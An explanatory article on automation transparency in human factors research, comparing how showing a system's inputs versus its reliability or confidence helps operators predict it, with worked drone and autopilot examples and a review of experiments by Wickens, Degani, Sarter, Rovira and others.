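# Input and output transparency: which makes an automated system more predictable?

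## What are the stages of automation, and what can be shown at each?

Automation transparency means showing the operators of an automated system something of how it works or how well it performs. Psychologists and engineers have studied it largely in aviation, process plants and the control of uncrewed vehicles, where an operator has to judge, sometimes within seconds, whether to go along with a machine. For example, an aid on a control-room screen might recommend which of several targets to deal with first. Its designers could display the distance to each target, which the aid uses to rank them. This is input transparency, which means showing the operator the data a system works from or naming the factors it considers. The designers could also tell the operator that nine in ten of the aid's recommendations turn out right. Information about how good a system's results are is called output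 transparency.

According to an argument based on the work of the psychologist Christopher Wickens, input transparency helps an operator predict an automated system more than output transparency does. "Predict" here can mean foreseeing what the system will do (for example, that it will pick the nearest target) or whether it will be right (for example, that it probably won't be in the current fog). An operator can do one without the other, just as someone can predict what a stopped clock will show but need another clock to know whether it is right.

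To define the inputs and outputs of an automated system, one has to break the system down, usually by dividing its work into stages.

### Four stages, and two groups of them

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (2000) divides automation into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage depends on the one before it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens offered the model as a basis for deciding which functions of a system to automate, and how far. Its stages nearly match the verbs in Lee and See's definition of automation, in *Trust in automation* (2004), as technology that "actively selects data, transforms information, makes decisions, or controls processes". *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* (2020) matches the four stages to what a person does unaided: sensing, perceiving, deciding and responding.

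A home heating controller goes through all four stages. At 4 a.m. it collects a reading of 15 °C from a sensor in the hall, a reading of −2 °C from a sensor outdoors, and the household's request for 19 °C by 7 a.m., which is acquisition. It then calculates that the house needs two hours to warm up, which is analysis. It decides to start the boiler at 5 a.m., and at that time it opens the gas valve and runs the pump.

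A manufacturer could stop automating after any stage. A plain wall thermometer shows the temperature and leaves the rest to the household. A more advanced one might display "two hours to warm up" and let the household decide when to turn on the heating. Many real devices help with a single stage. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, a talk for NASA, Wickens (2021) gives the examples of an alarm for noticing, a weather forecast model for understanding, a collision-avoidance adviser for deciding and an electric can opener for doing.

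In the model, automation also varies in level, which is how much of the work it takes over within a stage. Wickens's example is an aid that helps pilots avoid other aircraft. At a low level of early-stage automation, it displays all nearby traffic, and at a high level it displays only the aircraft most likely to be a threat. At a low level of late-stage automation, it offers options, such as climbing or turning left, and at a high level it orders a climb and may fly it too. Wickens calls the combination of stage and level the degree of automation, which rises as a system works at a later stage or takes over more within a stage.

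Later in his career, Wickens often combines the four stages into two. In the NASA talk, he calls them "situation assessment", or working out what is going on, and "decision and action", or working out what to do about it. He notes that there are "actually 4 stages; but for simplicity here, 2". In air traffic control, an aid that detects a coming conflict between two aircraft belongs to the first of these, and an aid that advises a manoeuvre to resolve it belongs to the second.

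There is a reason for the grouping beyond convenience. A diagnosis has a fact to answer to. If the controller calculates that the house needs two hours, a thermometer will settle whether that was right. Starting the boiler at five is a different sort of output, because it also depends on how much the household minds a cold kitchen compared with a larger gas bill, and the trade-off that the manufacturer built in may not be theirs. An operator can therefore disagree with a late-stage aid that has made no mistake of fact. This is awkward for anyone who wants to put a single reliability figure on such an aid. (Wickens also holds that late-stage automation costs operators more when it fails, which is a separate claim with its own evidence.)

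### What the automation does and what the operator sees

The stages describe which parts of a task are automated. A designer can decide separately which part of the automated work the operator sees. The fully automatic heating controller could have a blank front panel, a panel showing the two temperatures, or a sticker stating that the house will be warm on 95 mornings in 100. The degree of automation is the same in all three cases.

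Early-stage automation and input transparency are easy to confuse because a single display can be both. Wickens's talk describes experiments by Fitri Trapsilawati in which air traffic controllers had a radar picture from above and an aid that recommended manoeuvres. Half of them also had a side view that plotted the altitudes of the aircraft. Wickens treats the side view as transparency, since it lets the controller see the situation that the aid is meant to resolve. Yet on one slide he also lists the side view and the decision aid as two "forms of ATC automation". Both descriptions are fair, because a picture of altitudes is early-stage automation when it stands alone and becomes input transparency once a later stage uses the same altitudes to produce advice.

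For the heating controller, the things that a panel might show sort out roughly as follows.

| What the panel shows | Example | Kind of transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Raw data | Hall 15 °C, outdoors −2 °C | Input |
| Named factors | "Uses hall and outdoor temperature" | Input, without the values |
| Rules | "25 minutes per missing degree, plus 20 in frost" | Between input and output |
| Overall reliability | "Warm on time on 95 mornings in 100" | Output |
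| Case-by-case confidence | "80% likely to be warm by seven today" | Output, but sensitive to the inputs |

The table omits the controller's choice of five o'clock because output transparency concerns how good the output is, and that choice is the output itself. The household sees the choice, or at least hears the boiler, whatever the panel shows.

Rules are hard to classify as input or output because they determine how one is turned into the other. Experimenters seldom show rules, factors and data separately. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024) describes an experiment with an aid that recommends which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission. The fuller display showed the environmental factors the aid had taken into account, the amount it had added or subtracted for each, and the resulting scores. It therefore provided input transparency along with much of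 the calculation.

Case-by-case confidence is harder still to classify. It describes the output, as the chance that a particular piece of advice is right, but a sensible system will compute that chance from the inputs. The figure will drop when, say, the outdoor sensor gives erratic readings, so an operator who watches it learns that something about the inputs has changed, though not what. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* distinguishes this kind of confidence from uncertainty about an input. An operator warned that fog may affect a vehicle's speed still has to work out what that means for the advice, whereas a message that the aid is "somewhat confident" gives the result of that assessment.

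Each of the four stages except the last produces output that becomes input to the next. For example, "two hours to warm up" is the output of the analysis and an input to the decision. The terms "input" and "output" are therefore ambiguous unless the stage is specified. For a decision aid, "inputs" most naturally means whatever goes into the final recommendation.

Researchers do not agree on how much of this to call transparency. *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* defines it as the amount of raw or processed information that a system gives the person, which would cover nearly everything in the table. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (2019), a set of studies in a nuclear power plant simulator, describes an old interface design principle that operators should be able to directly observe the automation's responsibilities, capabilities, goals, activities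 and effects. A widely used military model has three levels, for goals, reasons and projected outcomes. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* quotes a 2003 definition by Mica Endsley and colleagues, which refers to enhancing the "understandability and predictability of a system".

That last definition counts whatever makes a system predictable as transparency, so it can't be used to test whether transparency makes systems predictable. It is safer to define a kind of transparency by what the designer puts on the screen, and then measure its effect on the operator.

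The literature is particularly divided on whether a system's rating of its own confidence counts as transparency. Short (2026), in *Weather Forecasting Automation Error Type, Reliability, and Transparency Affect Use*, a master's thesis that Wickens co-advised, distinguishes a system's reliability from its transparency, which is the display of its inner workings. The thesis then lists confidence ratings as one of three forms of transparency, along with explanations of how the system works and the raw data. *Transparent systems, opaque results*, a study of a collision-avoidance aid that Wickens co-authored, also calls confidence estimates a form of transparency. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* treats confidence separately because it concerns statistical uncertainty and gives no insight into how the system works. None of these usages is wrong, but a finding that "transparency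 helps" or "transparency does not help" may rest on a display of raw data in one experiment and on a confidence percentage in another.

Wickens uses the word "transparency" broadly. In the NASA talk, it means both an explanation of what automation is doing and why, and a clear depiction of "the input to automation: that is, the raw data that automation is processing". *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens's slides for a talk to the US National Academies, lists four things under one heading for use while the automation is running: an intuitive display, the system's statement of its own reliability, its reasons for a decision, and the raw data, with which "the human can check automation's work". A separate heading covers what operators can learn in training, before they use the system, such as the conditions in which it is likely to fail. For example, a driver might learn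 that a car's sensor cannot pick out low-contrast objects in poor visibility.

Wickens's work clearly includes the idea of showing people the inputs. But neither talk contrasts input transparency with output transparency, or ranks them by how well they help people predict a system. Dividing a system into just inputs and outputs, either of which a designer may reveal, simplifies the published four-stage model. It also differs from Wickens's own two-way grouping, which separates diagnosis from decision. The simplification may still be a good one, but the claim built on it needs evidence from experiments and can't be justified by citing the model.

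### Reliability, dependence and calibrated trust

Reliability is the share of cases in which a system's advice or action is correct. Wickens writes it as r = 1 − p(f), where p(f) is the probability of failure. Many aids are useful even when their reliability is not very high. According to Wickens, an aid for detecting aircraft conflicts outperforms an unaided controller when its reliability is above about 75%, and *Human Trust-based Feedback Control* cites gains from early-stage automation at a reliability as low as 70%.

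The meaning of the reliability figure depends on what counts as a failure. Short's participants used a snowfall forecast to decide whether to close a school, which should close if six inches or more fall. If the forecast is four inches and six fall, the school wrongly stays open. If the forecast is three inches and five fall, the forecast is also off by two inches, but staying open is the right decision. An engineer could therefore report quite different reliabilities for the same model depending on whether they scored the forecasts in inches or the resulting decisions.

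Dependence is how far people act on automation. It includes compliance, which is following the system's advice, and reliance, which is leaving the system to work unchecked, although many authors, including Lee and See, use "reliance" for both. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. They place it in a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and other factors can intervene between these steps. For example, an operator may trust an autopilot but have no time to engage it. Wickens adds that people ignore automation they trust because they enjoy the task, and use automation they distrust because they have too much to do or because the company requires it. He reports that the correlation between trust and dependence is positive but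 often low, and warns against using a trust questionnaire in place of a record of what people did.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) call overreliance misuse, and it can lead operators to stop monitoring the automation or to make biased decisions. They call the neglect of automation that would have helped disuse. Lee and See give examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit. In experiments with decision aids, misuse means accepting a piece of wrong advice, and disuse means rejecting a piece of correct advice. These narrower definitions let researchers count cases.

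Lee and See's remedy for both misuse and disuse is calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the automation can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capabilities (overtrust) leads to misuse, and trust that falls short of them (distrust) leads to disuse. Short describes the same ideal as trust that rises in proportion to reliability. Calibration alone is a rather weak requirement, and Lee and See add two more, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. If an aid improves from 60% to 95% correct and the operator's trust rises only from 7 to 7.5 out of 10, resolution is poor. Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular function of the system or a particular moment. An operator with high temporal specificity trusts the aid less when fog comes in and more when it lifts.

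A single figure for overall reliability can bring an operator's average trust to the right level, but it doesn't change with conditions such as fog or sunshine. To adjust their trust to the system's reliability in each case, operators need information that changes from case to case, such as raw data, confidence ratings or the view out of the window.

Lee and See distinguish three bases for trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its record so far. Process is how it operates, that is, whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether people are using it as they intended. Output transparency gives operators information about performance, while input transparency gives them information about process, or at least material from which they might infer it. Neither gives them much information about purpose.

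In their main discussion, Lee and See list predictability under performance rather than process, next to reliability and ability, and call a system predictable if it has behaved consistently. But in a table that sorts earlier authors' terms into the three bases, they put the "predictability" of a 1967 study under process. The inconsistency is small and probably accidental, but it reflects a real ambiguity, since people can learn to predict a machine either by watching its results for long enough or by understanding how it works. Lee and See allow for inference both ways, from observed performance to the underlying mechanism and from the mechanism to expected performance.

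### Telling right advice from wrong

In experiments on decision aids, the percentage of correct decisions is too coarse a measure of how well operators use the aid. Signal detection theory, a standard tool in psychology, provides four measures. The hit rate is the share of correct advice that the operator accepts. The correct rejection rate is the share of wrong advice that the operator rejects. Sensitivity (d′, or "d prime") is how well the operator tells correct advice from wrong advice. Response bias (c) is how inclined the operator is to agree whether or not the advice is correct. By the usual convention, a negative c means the operator tends to agree.

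With H for the hit rate and F for the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts (one minus the correct rejection rate), the formulas are:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.9 becomes about 1.28. Because z is infinite at 0 and 1, experimenters adjust those rates slightly towards the middle. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of cases.

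The counts below are invented. Three operators each receive 100 pieces of advice, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong.

| Operator | Correct advice accepted (of 80) | Wrong advice rejected (of 20) | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeable | 72 | 8 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 1.03 | −0.77 |
| Wary | 32 | 18 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 1.03 | +0.77 |
| Discerning | 72 | 16 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 2.12 | −0.22 |

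The agreeable and the wary operator are equally good at telling correct advice from wrong, and differ only in how readily they accept it. The wary operator rejects 48 pieces of correct advice, which is a great deal of disuse, and so makes only 50 right decisions in 100, compared with the agreeable operator's 80. With an aid that is right four times in five, some leaning towards agreement is good policy. But accepting all of the aid's advice would also give 80 right decisions, and only the discerning operator, with 88, does better.

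A display can therefore raise the hit rate in two ways. It can help operators tell good advice from bad, which raises d′. Or it can merely make them more willing to accept advice, which lowers c and the correct rejection rate, so they also accept more of the aid's mistakes. Readers cannot tell which of these happened from an experiment that reports only hit rates or only trust.

Some authors apply the same words to the machine, which can cause confusion. In Short's thesis, a "hit" is a forecast that correctly calls for closing the school, and a "false alarm" is one that calls for closing it needlessly. There the terms describe the forecasts, whereas in the table above they describe the decisions of the person who chooses whether to believe them.

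Even d′ captures only part of what "predictable" means. It measures whether people can tell if a system is right or wrong after they see its advice. To test whether they can predict the advice itself, an experimenter would have to ask them before it appears.

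## Why might seeing the inputs make a system easier to predict?

An automated system that follows a fixed rule does the same thing whenever it receives the same inputs, so an operator who knows the rule and sees the inputs can work out what the system will do before it acts. A reliability figure is only the share of cases in which the system acts correctly. An operator who knows that a system is right nine times in ten, but doesn't know its rule or inputs, can't work out from that figure what it will do next.

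The claim that seeing a system's inputs makes its next action easier to predict is close to a truism. It is more debatable if "predict" also covers whether the system will be right in a given case and how often it will be wrong in the long run. Different people need different predictions. A controller who has to keep helicopters out of a drone's way needs to know where the drone will go, whether or not it should be going there. The drone's operator, who can overrule it, needs to know whether a particular choice is good. Someone deciding whether to buy ten more drones needs to know the long-run error rate.

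### A drone and four beacons

Consider an invented rescue drone that receives signals from four emergency beacons. It measures the distance to each beacon and flies to the nearest. Over many flights, it goes to each of the four equally often. The measurements are slightly noisy, so the drone sometimes picks a beacon that is not really the nearest, and it is right on 85% of flights. (All its errors come from the measurements. A fault in the calculation would raise different problems.)

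An operator who knows only the 85% figure has to guess the destination, and will guess correctly 25% of the time. Greater reliability would not help, because a drone that is right on 99% of flights still has four possible destinations. The figure becomes useful only if the operator can find the nearest beacon in some other way, such as from a survey map. They can then predict that the drone will go there, and will be correct on 85% of flights.

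Now suppose a screen shows the drone's own measurements: 410 m to the north beacon, 650 m to the east, 700 m to the south and 980 m to the west. An operator who knows the rule can immediately predict that the drone will fly to the north beacon. They can predict its choice on every flight, even when it mismeasures the distances, because it still flies to the beacon with the smallest measurement. The drone's measurements are more useful for prediction than the true distances, which show only where it should go.

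Predicting whether the drone is right takes a further fact, which is where its errors fall. Suppose that on 75% of flights one beacon is nearest by a wide margin, and the drone picks correctly on 95% of these clear cases. The other 25% are near-ties, such as 410 m against 420 m, and here the drone is right only 55% of the time. The two kinds of flight together give the overall figure:

0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.55 = 0.85

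In 400 flights the drone makes 60 mistakes, and 45 of them fall in the 100 near-ties. Suppose also that the operator has a camera view of the terrain and, without the drone's help, picks the right beacon in 70% of near-ties. If the operator always accepts the drone's choice, 340 of the 400 flights go to the right place (85%). If the operator accepts it in the 300 clear cases and decides the near-ties alone, 285 + 70 = 355 flights go to the right place (88.75%).

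The overall figure cannot support this policy because it is the same on every flight. It is correct as an average but never matches the true chance of success on a given flight, which is either 95% or 55%. The distances change from flight to flight, and a small gap between the two lowest indicates a near-tie.

How much the operator gains depends on their skill. If they choose correctly in a share q of near-ties, the overall success rate is 0.7125 + 0.25q, which exceeds 85% only when q is above 0.55. An operator who does no better than a coin toss would lower the rate to 83.75%, and should leave the drone alone even though they can see exactly which flights are risky.

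The gain also depends on the errors clustering where the distances are close, which is a reasonable assumption for noisy measurements. *Transparent systems, opaque results* makes the same assumption about a simulated ship-collision aid, whose errors the experimenters programmed to be most common when the two possible turns were about equally safe. But if the drone's errors came from a loose cable that failed at random, the chance of success would be 85% however close the distances were. The distances would still reveal the destination, but they would no longer help anyone decide when to overrule the drone.

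### How a confidence rating compares

The example makes a strong case against a single reliability figure, but a much weaker one against output transparency in general. Suppose the screen hides the distances and shows an accurate confidence rating with each choice, either 95% or 55%. The operator can accept the choices rated 95%, decide the others, and reach the same 88.75%.

Operators also need to know less to use the rating. An operator who sees 410 m and 420 m has to know that the drone can't reliably measure a 10 m gap. Someone who has learned only the rule "it flies to the nearest" doesn't know this, and could predict every destination without suspecting that some choices are less certain than others. The 55% rating already accounts for the size of the gap and the noise.

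| What the operator wants to predict | Overall figure of 85% | Distances and the rule | Accurate confidence on each flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the drone will go | 25% by guessing | Certain | 25% by guessing |
| Whether this choice is right | 85% every time | 95% or 55%, if they know that near-ties are risky | 95% or 55% |
| How often it is wrong in the long run | 15% | Unknown without further facts | 15%, by averaging the ratings |

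Seeing the inputs is therefore clearly best only for predicting the action. It is as useful as accurate confidence ratings for predicting whether a given choice is right, and less useful than either kind of output information for predicting the long-run error rate. To work out that rate from the inputs, an operator would need to know how noisy the measurements are and how often near-ties occur, which an engineer would have to determine from logs.

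Much depends on whether the confidence rating is accurate. A designer has to estimate it somehow, and a drone that rated its near-ties at 90% would mislead its operator. Showing the distances requires no such estimate. But neither display would reveal the 15 mistakes in 400 flights that the drone makes in clear cases, because on those flights the measurements show a comfortable margin and the rating is 95%.

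*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* sets out two ways the two kinds of information could interact. Each makes errors easier to predict, so an operator who has one may not need the other. Alternatively, a low confidence rating could prompt the operator to examine the inputs when an error is most likely. With the drone, a rating of 55% would show that the choice needs a second look, and the distances would show that only the north and east beacons are in contention. Experiments can test which of these happens in practice.

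### Knowing what the machine depends on

The drone's operator has the right distances and knows the rule. *Some Formal Aspects of Human-Automation Interaction*, a report for NASA by Degani, Heymann and colleagues (2000), examines what happens when one of these is missing. It distinguishes the display from the "user-model", the user's beliefs about how the machine behaves, which usually come from training and manuals. The user can predict the machine reliably only if both are adequate for the task.

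They illustrate this with a small abstract machine that can reach its final state by more than one route. A condition called C1 determines whether it passes through a particular state on the way. Users who care only about the final state can ignore C1, because the machine gets there in any case. But a user who needs the machine to pass through that particular state must know whether C1 is true before starting it. If the display doesn't show this, even a user who understands the machine perfectly has to guess. An indicator for C1 doesn't help a user who has never learned that the route depends on it.

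Seeing the inputs helps an operator predict the system only if the operator also knows the rule it applies to them. This seriously qualifies the argument for input transparency.

The requirement has a compact form. Let D(x) be what the operator sees when the inputs are x. An operator who knows the rule can predict the action only if any two situations that look the same lead to the same action:

if D(x) = D(x′), then f(x) = f(x′)

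To predict what a machine will do, a user needs to see information that differs whenever the machine's behavior differs. Otherwise, the machine appears to behave at random, even though it is following its rule exactly. A fixed reliability figure is the extreme case because it is the same in every situation, so it could meet this requirement only for a machine that always does the same thing.

Degani and colleagues studied a jetliner's autopilot through extensive simulator flights and found a real failure of this kind. The pilot dials in a target altitude, and as the aircraft nears it, the autopilot enters a "capture" mode to level off there. If the pilot turns the dial again during capture, the result depends on the altitude at which the capture began. In a climb, if the new target is above that altitude, the aircraft will level off at the new target. If the new target is below it, the autopilot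 ignores the change and the aircraft keeps climbing with no altitude to stop at, which pilots call "killing the capture".

In an example with invented figures, an aircraft is climbing to 27,000 feet. Its autopilot began to capture that altitude at 26,655 feet, and the aircraft is now at 26,800. If the pilot dials in 26,700 feet, the autopilot will capture it. If the pilot dials in 26,600, the aircraft will keep climbing. Both settings are slightly below the aircraft, and the pilot cannot tell which result to expect because no display on board shows or records a necessary input, the altitude at which capture began. The manufacturer's training manual also implied that any new target the aircraft had already passed would cancel the capture, which is false for 26,700 feet.

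Degani and colleagues also quote a pilot's incident report. An aircraft was climbing to 27,000 feet when air traffic control cleared it to descend to 24,000. It was already in capture mode, and when the first officer dialled in 24,000 it kept climbing at about 300 feet per minute. Neither pilot noticed until a controller asked for their altitude at 28,500 feet. The incident is good evidence that pilots can fail to predict an autopilot, but a weaker example of a missing input causing that failure. The new target was far below the aircraft, so the crew could have predicted the continued climb even from the manual's oversimplified rule. They needed to know that rule and think of it at the right moment, or to notice the slow climb, and a display of the capture-start altitude might not have helped.

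### When the argument holds

The drone example satisfies several conditions that a real system may not. One is that the screen shows the inputs the system uses. Suppose the screen shows distances but the drone flies towards the strongest radio signal. Nearer beacons usually have stronger signals, so the operator will usually predict the right destination. But when a hill blocks the nearest beacon, the operator will predict the wrong one and have no warning. For the same reason, "inputs" has to include any stored values that affect the action, such as the capture-start altitude, which reflects what the aircraft was doing some time earlier rather than a current sensor reading.

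However, a system doesn't have to show everything it uses. Degani and colleagues look for the least detailed display that still lets the user predict what matters for the task. In one of their examples, a machine has four states and three buttons, and the user must never put it in the fourth state. To know which buttons are safe, the user has to distinguish the first state from the second and third, but doesn't need to tell the second and third apart. Likewise, an operator who needs to know only whether the drone will cross a river could manage with two numbers, the shortest distance on each bank.

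The operator must also know the rule. They can learn it from instruction, or perhaps by watching the inputs and the resulting actions. If a drone picked among four beacons at random, the chance that it would go to the nearest one five times running is (1/4)⁵, or about one in a thousand, so an operator who sees this has good reason to think that distance matters. They could not have learned it from a list of destinations without the distances. But five flights won't show whether the rule is "nearest" or "strongest signal", because both nearly always lead to the same beacon. Operators may also have to depend on some systems before they have learned to predict them. Lee and See point out that operators can observe automation that carries out actions, such as a pump controller, only while they are relying on it.

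A rule that operators know may still be too complicated to apply. The autopilot's rule for starting a capture illustrates this. For a steady climb, the equation in the NASA report amounts to

h = v² / (2 × Nz × g)

where h is the distance below the target at which capture begins, v is the rate of climb, g is the acceleration due to gravity and Nz is the acceleration during the levelling-off, as a multiple of g. If Nz is 0.05 (an invented value), an aircraft climbing at 2,000 feet per minute starts to level off about 345 feet below its target. At 4,000 feet per minute the distance is four times as great, nearly 1,400 feet. A pilot could see every quantity in the formula and still have no hope of using it while talking to air traffic control.

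A rule can be harder to apply in some cases than in others. The aid in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* compares two uncrewed vehicles on travel time, fuel consumption and how easily others could discover them, using weights that the experimenters set in advance for each mission. When one factor has 80% of the weight, a person can look at that factor and mostly ignore the others. When two factors have 45% each, the person has to weigh them against each other, which takes longer even though the inputs are just as visible. If an operator finishes the calculation after the vehicle has left, it can explain the choice but is too late to predict it. When a system has learned its rule from data, the rule may be too long for anyone to apply.

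Designers can also give a system a rule that its operators already use. Goodrich and Boer (2003), in *Model-Based Human-Centered Task Automation*, did this for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. They describe a driver's mental model as a perceived state of the environment, a set of possible actions and a ranking of the consequences, and they use such models as templates for the automation. The controller is meant to respond to the kinds of cue that drivers perceive. The driver can then see the main input, the car in front, and already has a feel for when to brake. Goodrich and Boer report experimental support for the approach, but their hypothesis concerns natural and safe interaction in general rather than specifically whether drivers can predict the car.

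Goodrich and Boer also want operators to be able to identify the limits within which the automation works safely. Where drivers can easily detect those limits, Goodrich and Boer would rely on them to notice an exception and take over. Where drivers can't, the system has to convey its limits and indicate clearly when it is switching itself off. This implies that knowing a system's rule isn't always enough, since a driver may know exactly how a car follows the one ahead but not when it will stop being able to.

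### Simple rules and the binary bias

Psychology may explain why simple rules are easier to apply. *The Binary Bias* (Fisher and Keil, 2018) describes a tendency to impose categories on continuous data. When people sum up evidence, they sort it into two bins, such as "for" and "against", and judge by the difference between the bins. They pay too little attention to how strong each piece is.

The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* describes one study in which 605 participants each read 17 claims about the relation between two things, such as that a new medication makes hunger twice as likely, or four times less likely. They then rated their overall impression. The ratings followed what Fisher and Keil call an imbalance score, which is the number of claims on one side minus the number on the other, with strong and weak claims counting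 equally. The first claim people read also swayed them. *Seeing Stars* (2018) describes a similar pattern in online shopping, where people separate four- and five-star ratings from one- and two-star ratings but make too little of the difference between four and five stars.

*Transparent systems, opaque results* applies the idea to automation. A ship either obeys the rule to pass behind another vessel or violates it, and people who like to think in two categories should find this easy to understand and use. They should find it harder to follow an aid that balances safety against efficiency, both of which vary continuously. The paper calls this only a "plausible case" and notes that earlier research on transparency does not appear to have examined it. This caution is justified, because Fisher and Keil studied how people summarise evidence and did not ask anyone to apply a rule or predict a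 machine's behaviour. They suggest that the bias is a shortcut for handling a lot of information quickly, which fits the idea but does not show that a rule with only two outcomes makes a system more predictable.

If the bias does affect operators, it should make some rules harder to apply. For example, a drone might give each beacon a penalty between 0 and 1 for distance, for wind and for battery use, and fly to the beacon with the lowest total. If the north beacon has penalties of 0.3, 0.4 and 1.0, and the east beacon has 0.5, 0.6 and 0, the totals are 1.7 and 1.1, so the drone will fly east. But north is better on two of the three factors, so an operator who counts advantages will expect the drone to fly north, even if they can see every input and know the rule.

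The original drone avoids this problem because its rule depends only on which distance is smallest. Someone who reads 410 m and 420 m as "north is nearer" can still predict the destination. But they miss how narrow the margin is, which is the only sign on the screen that the drone may well be wrong. A confidence rating might not help them either, since they could read both 55% and 95% as "probably right".

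## Do operators cope better with errors when automation informs them than when it advises them?

The drone's operator could see both the drone's choice and the distances behind it. People in older experiments on imperfect automation usually saw less. Some used an aid that described the situation and left the decision to them, while others used an aid that told them what to do. The aid was sometimes wrong, and the experimenters compared how much each kind of error hurt performance. The experiments varied the stage at which the automation stopped, not how much of its working it displayed. Still, if people recover better from wrong information than from wrong advice, one possible reason is that they can see what the decision depends on.

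### Status displays and recommendations

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, had people identify aircraft and decide whether to engage them. An aid gave one group the status of each aircraft, another group a recommendation about what to do, and a third group both. When the aid was right, the kind of help made little difference. When it was wrong, the group with only status information suffered least. The information itself does not easily explain this advantage, because the group that received both kinds of help had it too.

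Ice on an aircraft's wings and ice on its tail can each cause a stall, but they call for nearly opposite responses. Lowering the nose and adding power helps a pilot recover from a wing stall but can make a tail stall worse. In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) had 27 pilots in three groups fly 20 simulated approaches in icing. One group had no aid, one had a status display showing the icing condition, and one had a command display showing how to respond.

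The status and command displays both helped pilots handle icing when they were accurate. When the displays were inaccurate, pilots did worse than those with no aid, and they did worst with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. But inaccurate status displays also did harm, since a pilot who believes a false report of tail ice can choose the wrong response even if the display doesn't recommend it.

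The status display wasn't showing the system's inputs, either. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), whose team included Sarter, describe a smart icing system that in effect uses the whole aircraft as an ice sensor. It measures how ice is changing the aircraft's performance and control in real time. The inputs to such a system are measurements of how the aircraft is flying, and "ice on the tail" is a conclusion drawn from them. A pilot who sees only that conclusion has no more access to the measurements than one who sees only a command. (McGuirl and Sarter later tested what happens when an icing aid also reports its confidence.)

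In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task*, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) came closer to displaying inputs. Their 18 participants matched enemy units to the friendly units that should engage them, using either information automation or one of three forms of decision automation. The aids were right either 60% or 80% of the time. At 80% reliability, the aid's errors reduced accuracy more with all three forms of decision automation than with information automation. At 60%, errors reduced accuracy with both kinds. Rovira and colleagues advised designers who can't guarantee fully reliable decision automation to provide information automation, or other tools that let users inspect the raw data.

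The experiment tested only the switch to information automation, not the effect of showing users the data behind a machine's decision.

### A table of distances

The information display in Rovira's task very probably listed the distances between units, so it would be an early case of showing people how close each target is. The evidence for this is indirect but fairly good. It comes from a master's thesis, *The Effects of Age and Working Memory Demands on Automation-Induced Complacency* (Leidheiser, 2016), which adapted the task and described the adapted display in detail. Participants saw a map with three friendly and three enemy units and had to find the closest pair, using the distance to headquarters to break ties. The information aid was a table of all nine pairs with the distance for each. The decision aid listed only the three closest pairs, with the best at the top.

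Younger participants had 10 seconds per trial and older participants had 20, while also watching for a radio call sign that changed every five seconds. Each person completed 160 trials. On a fifth of these, the table contained wrong distances, which participants could discover only by looking at the map. The table below gives the share of trials on which the 40 younger and 42 older adults chose the right pair.

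| Aid and trial | Younger adults | Older adults |
|---|---|---|
| Information aid, correct distances | 63% | 62% |
| Information aid, wrong distances | 40% | 39% |
| Decision aid, correct distances | 80% | 73% |
| Decision aid, wrong distances | 44% | 44% |

When the automation was wrong, people did slightly better with the decision aid than with the information aid, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = .07). They were also faster with the decision aid overall, taking 7.3 seconds rather than 8.3.

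Leidheiser nevertheless concludes that people were more complacent with the decision aid, where complacency means failing to monitor automation and check its work. The conclusion rests on the performance gap between trials with correct and wrong distances, which for younger adults was 23 percentage points with the information aid and 36 with the decision aid. The gap was wider with the decision aid because that aid helped more when it was right, so an operator choosing between the aids would have no reason to prefer the one with the smaller gap. Other reports of a "greater cost of failure" need the same check, because the phrase can mean that people performed worse than they would have with an aid that did less, or only that their performance dropped more because it started higher.

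The 63% accuracy is also surprisingly low because all nine distances on those trials were correct and on the screen, and participants mostly had to find the smallest. Leidheiser had even removed trials on which people ran out of time. Searching the table took attention that participants also needed for the call signs. Among older adults, scores on a test of working memory (the capacity to hold and use information over a few seconds) explained about 18% of the variation in accuracy with the information aid and 11% with the decision aid. The scores did not predict younger adults' accuracy with either aid. Leidheiser did not test whether the difference between 18% and 11% was more than chance, so this is only weak evidence that the information aid required more working memory.

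In this task the errors were in the distances themselves. In the drone example, the operator saw the same noisy measurements that the drone used, and a near-tie between them was a warning. Nothing in Leidheiser's wrong distances showed that they were wrong. Someone who relied on the full table would pick the wrong pair for the same reason as someone who relied on the shortlist. Displaying inputs protects people from bad data only if they have time to check the inputs against something else, such as the map.

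### The higher the tree

As the degree of automation rises, people perform better while the automation works and worse when it fails. Wickens calls this general pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The drop in performance should be greatest at the first failure, which operators don't expect.

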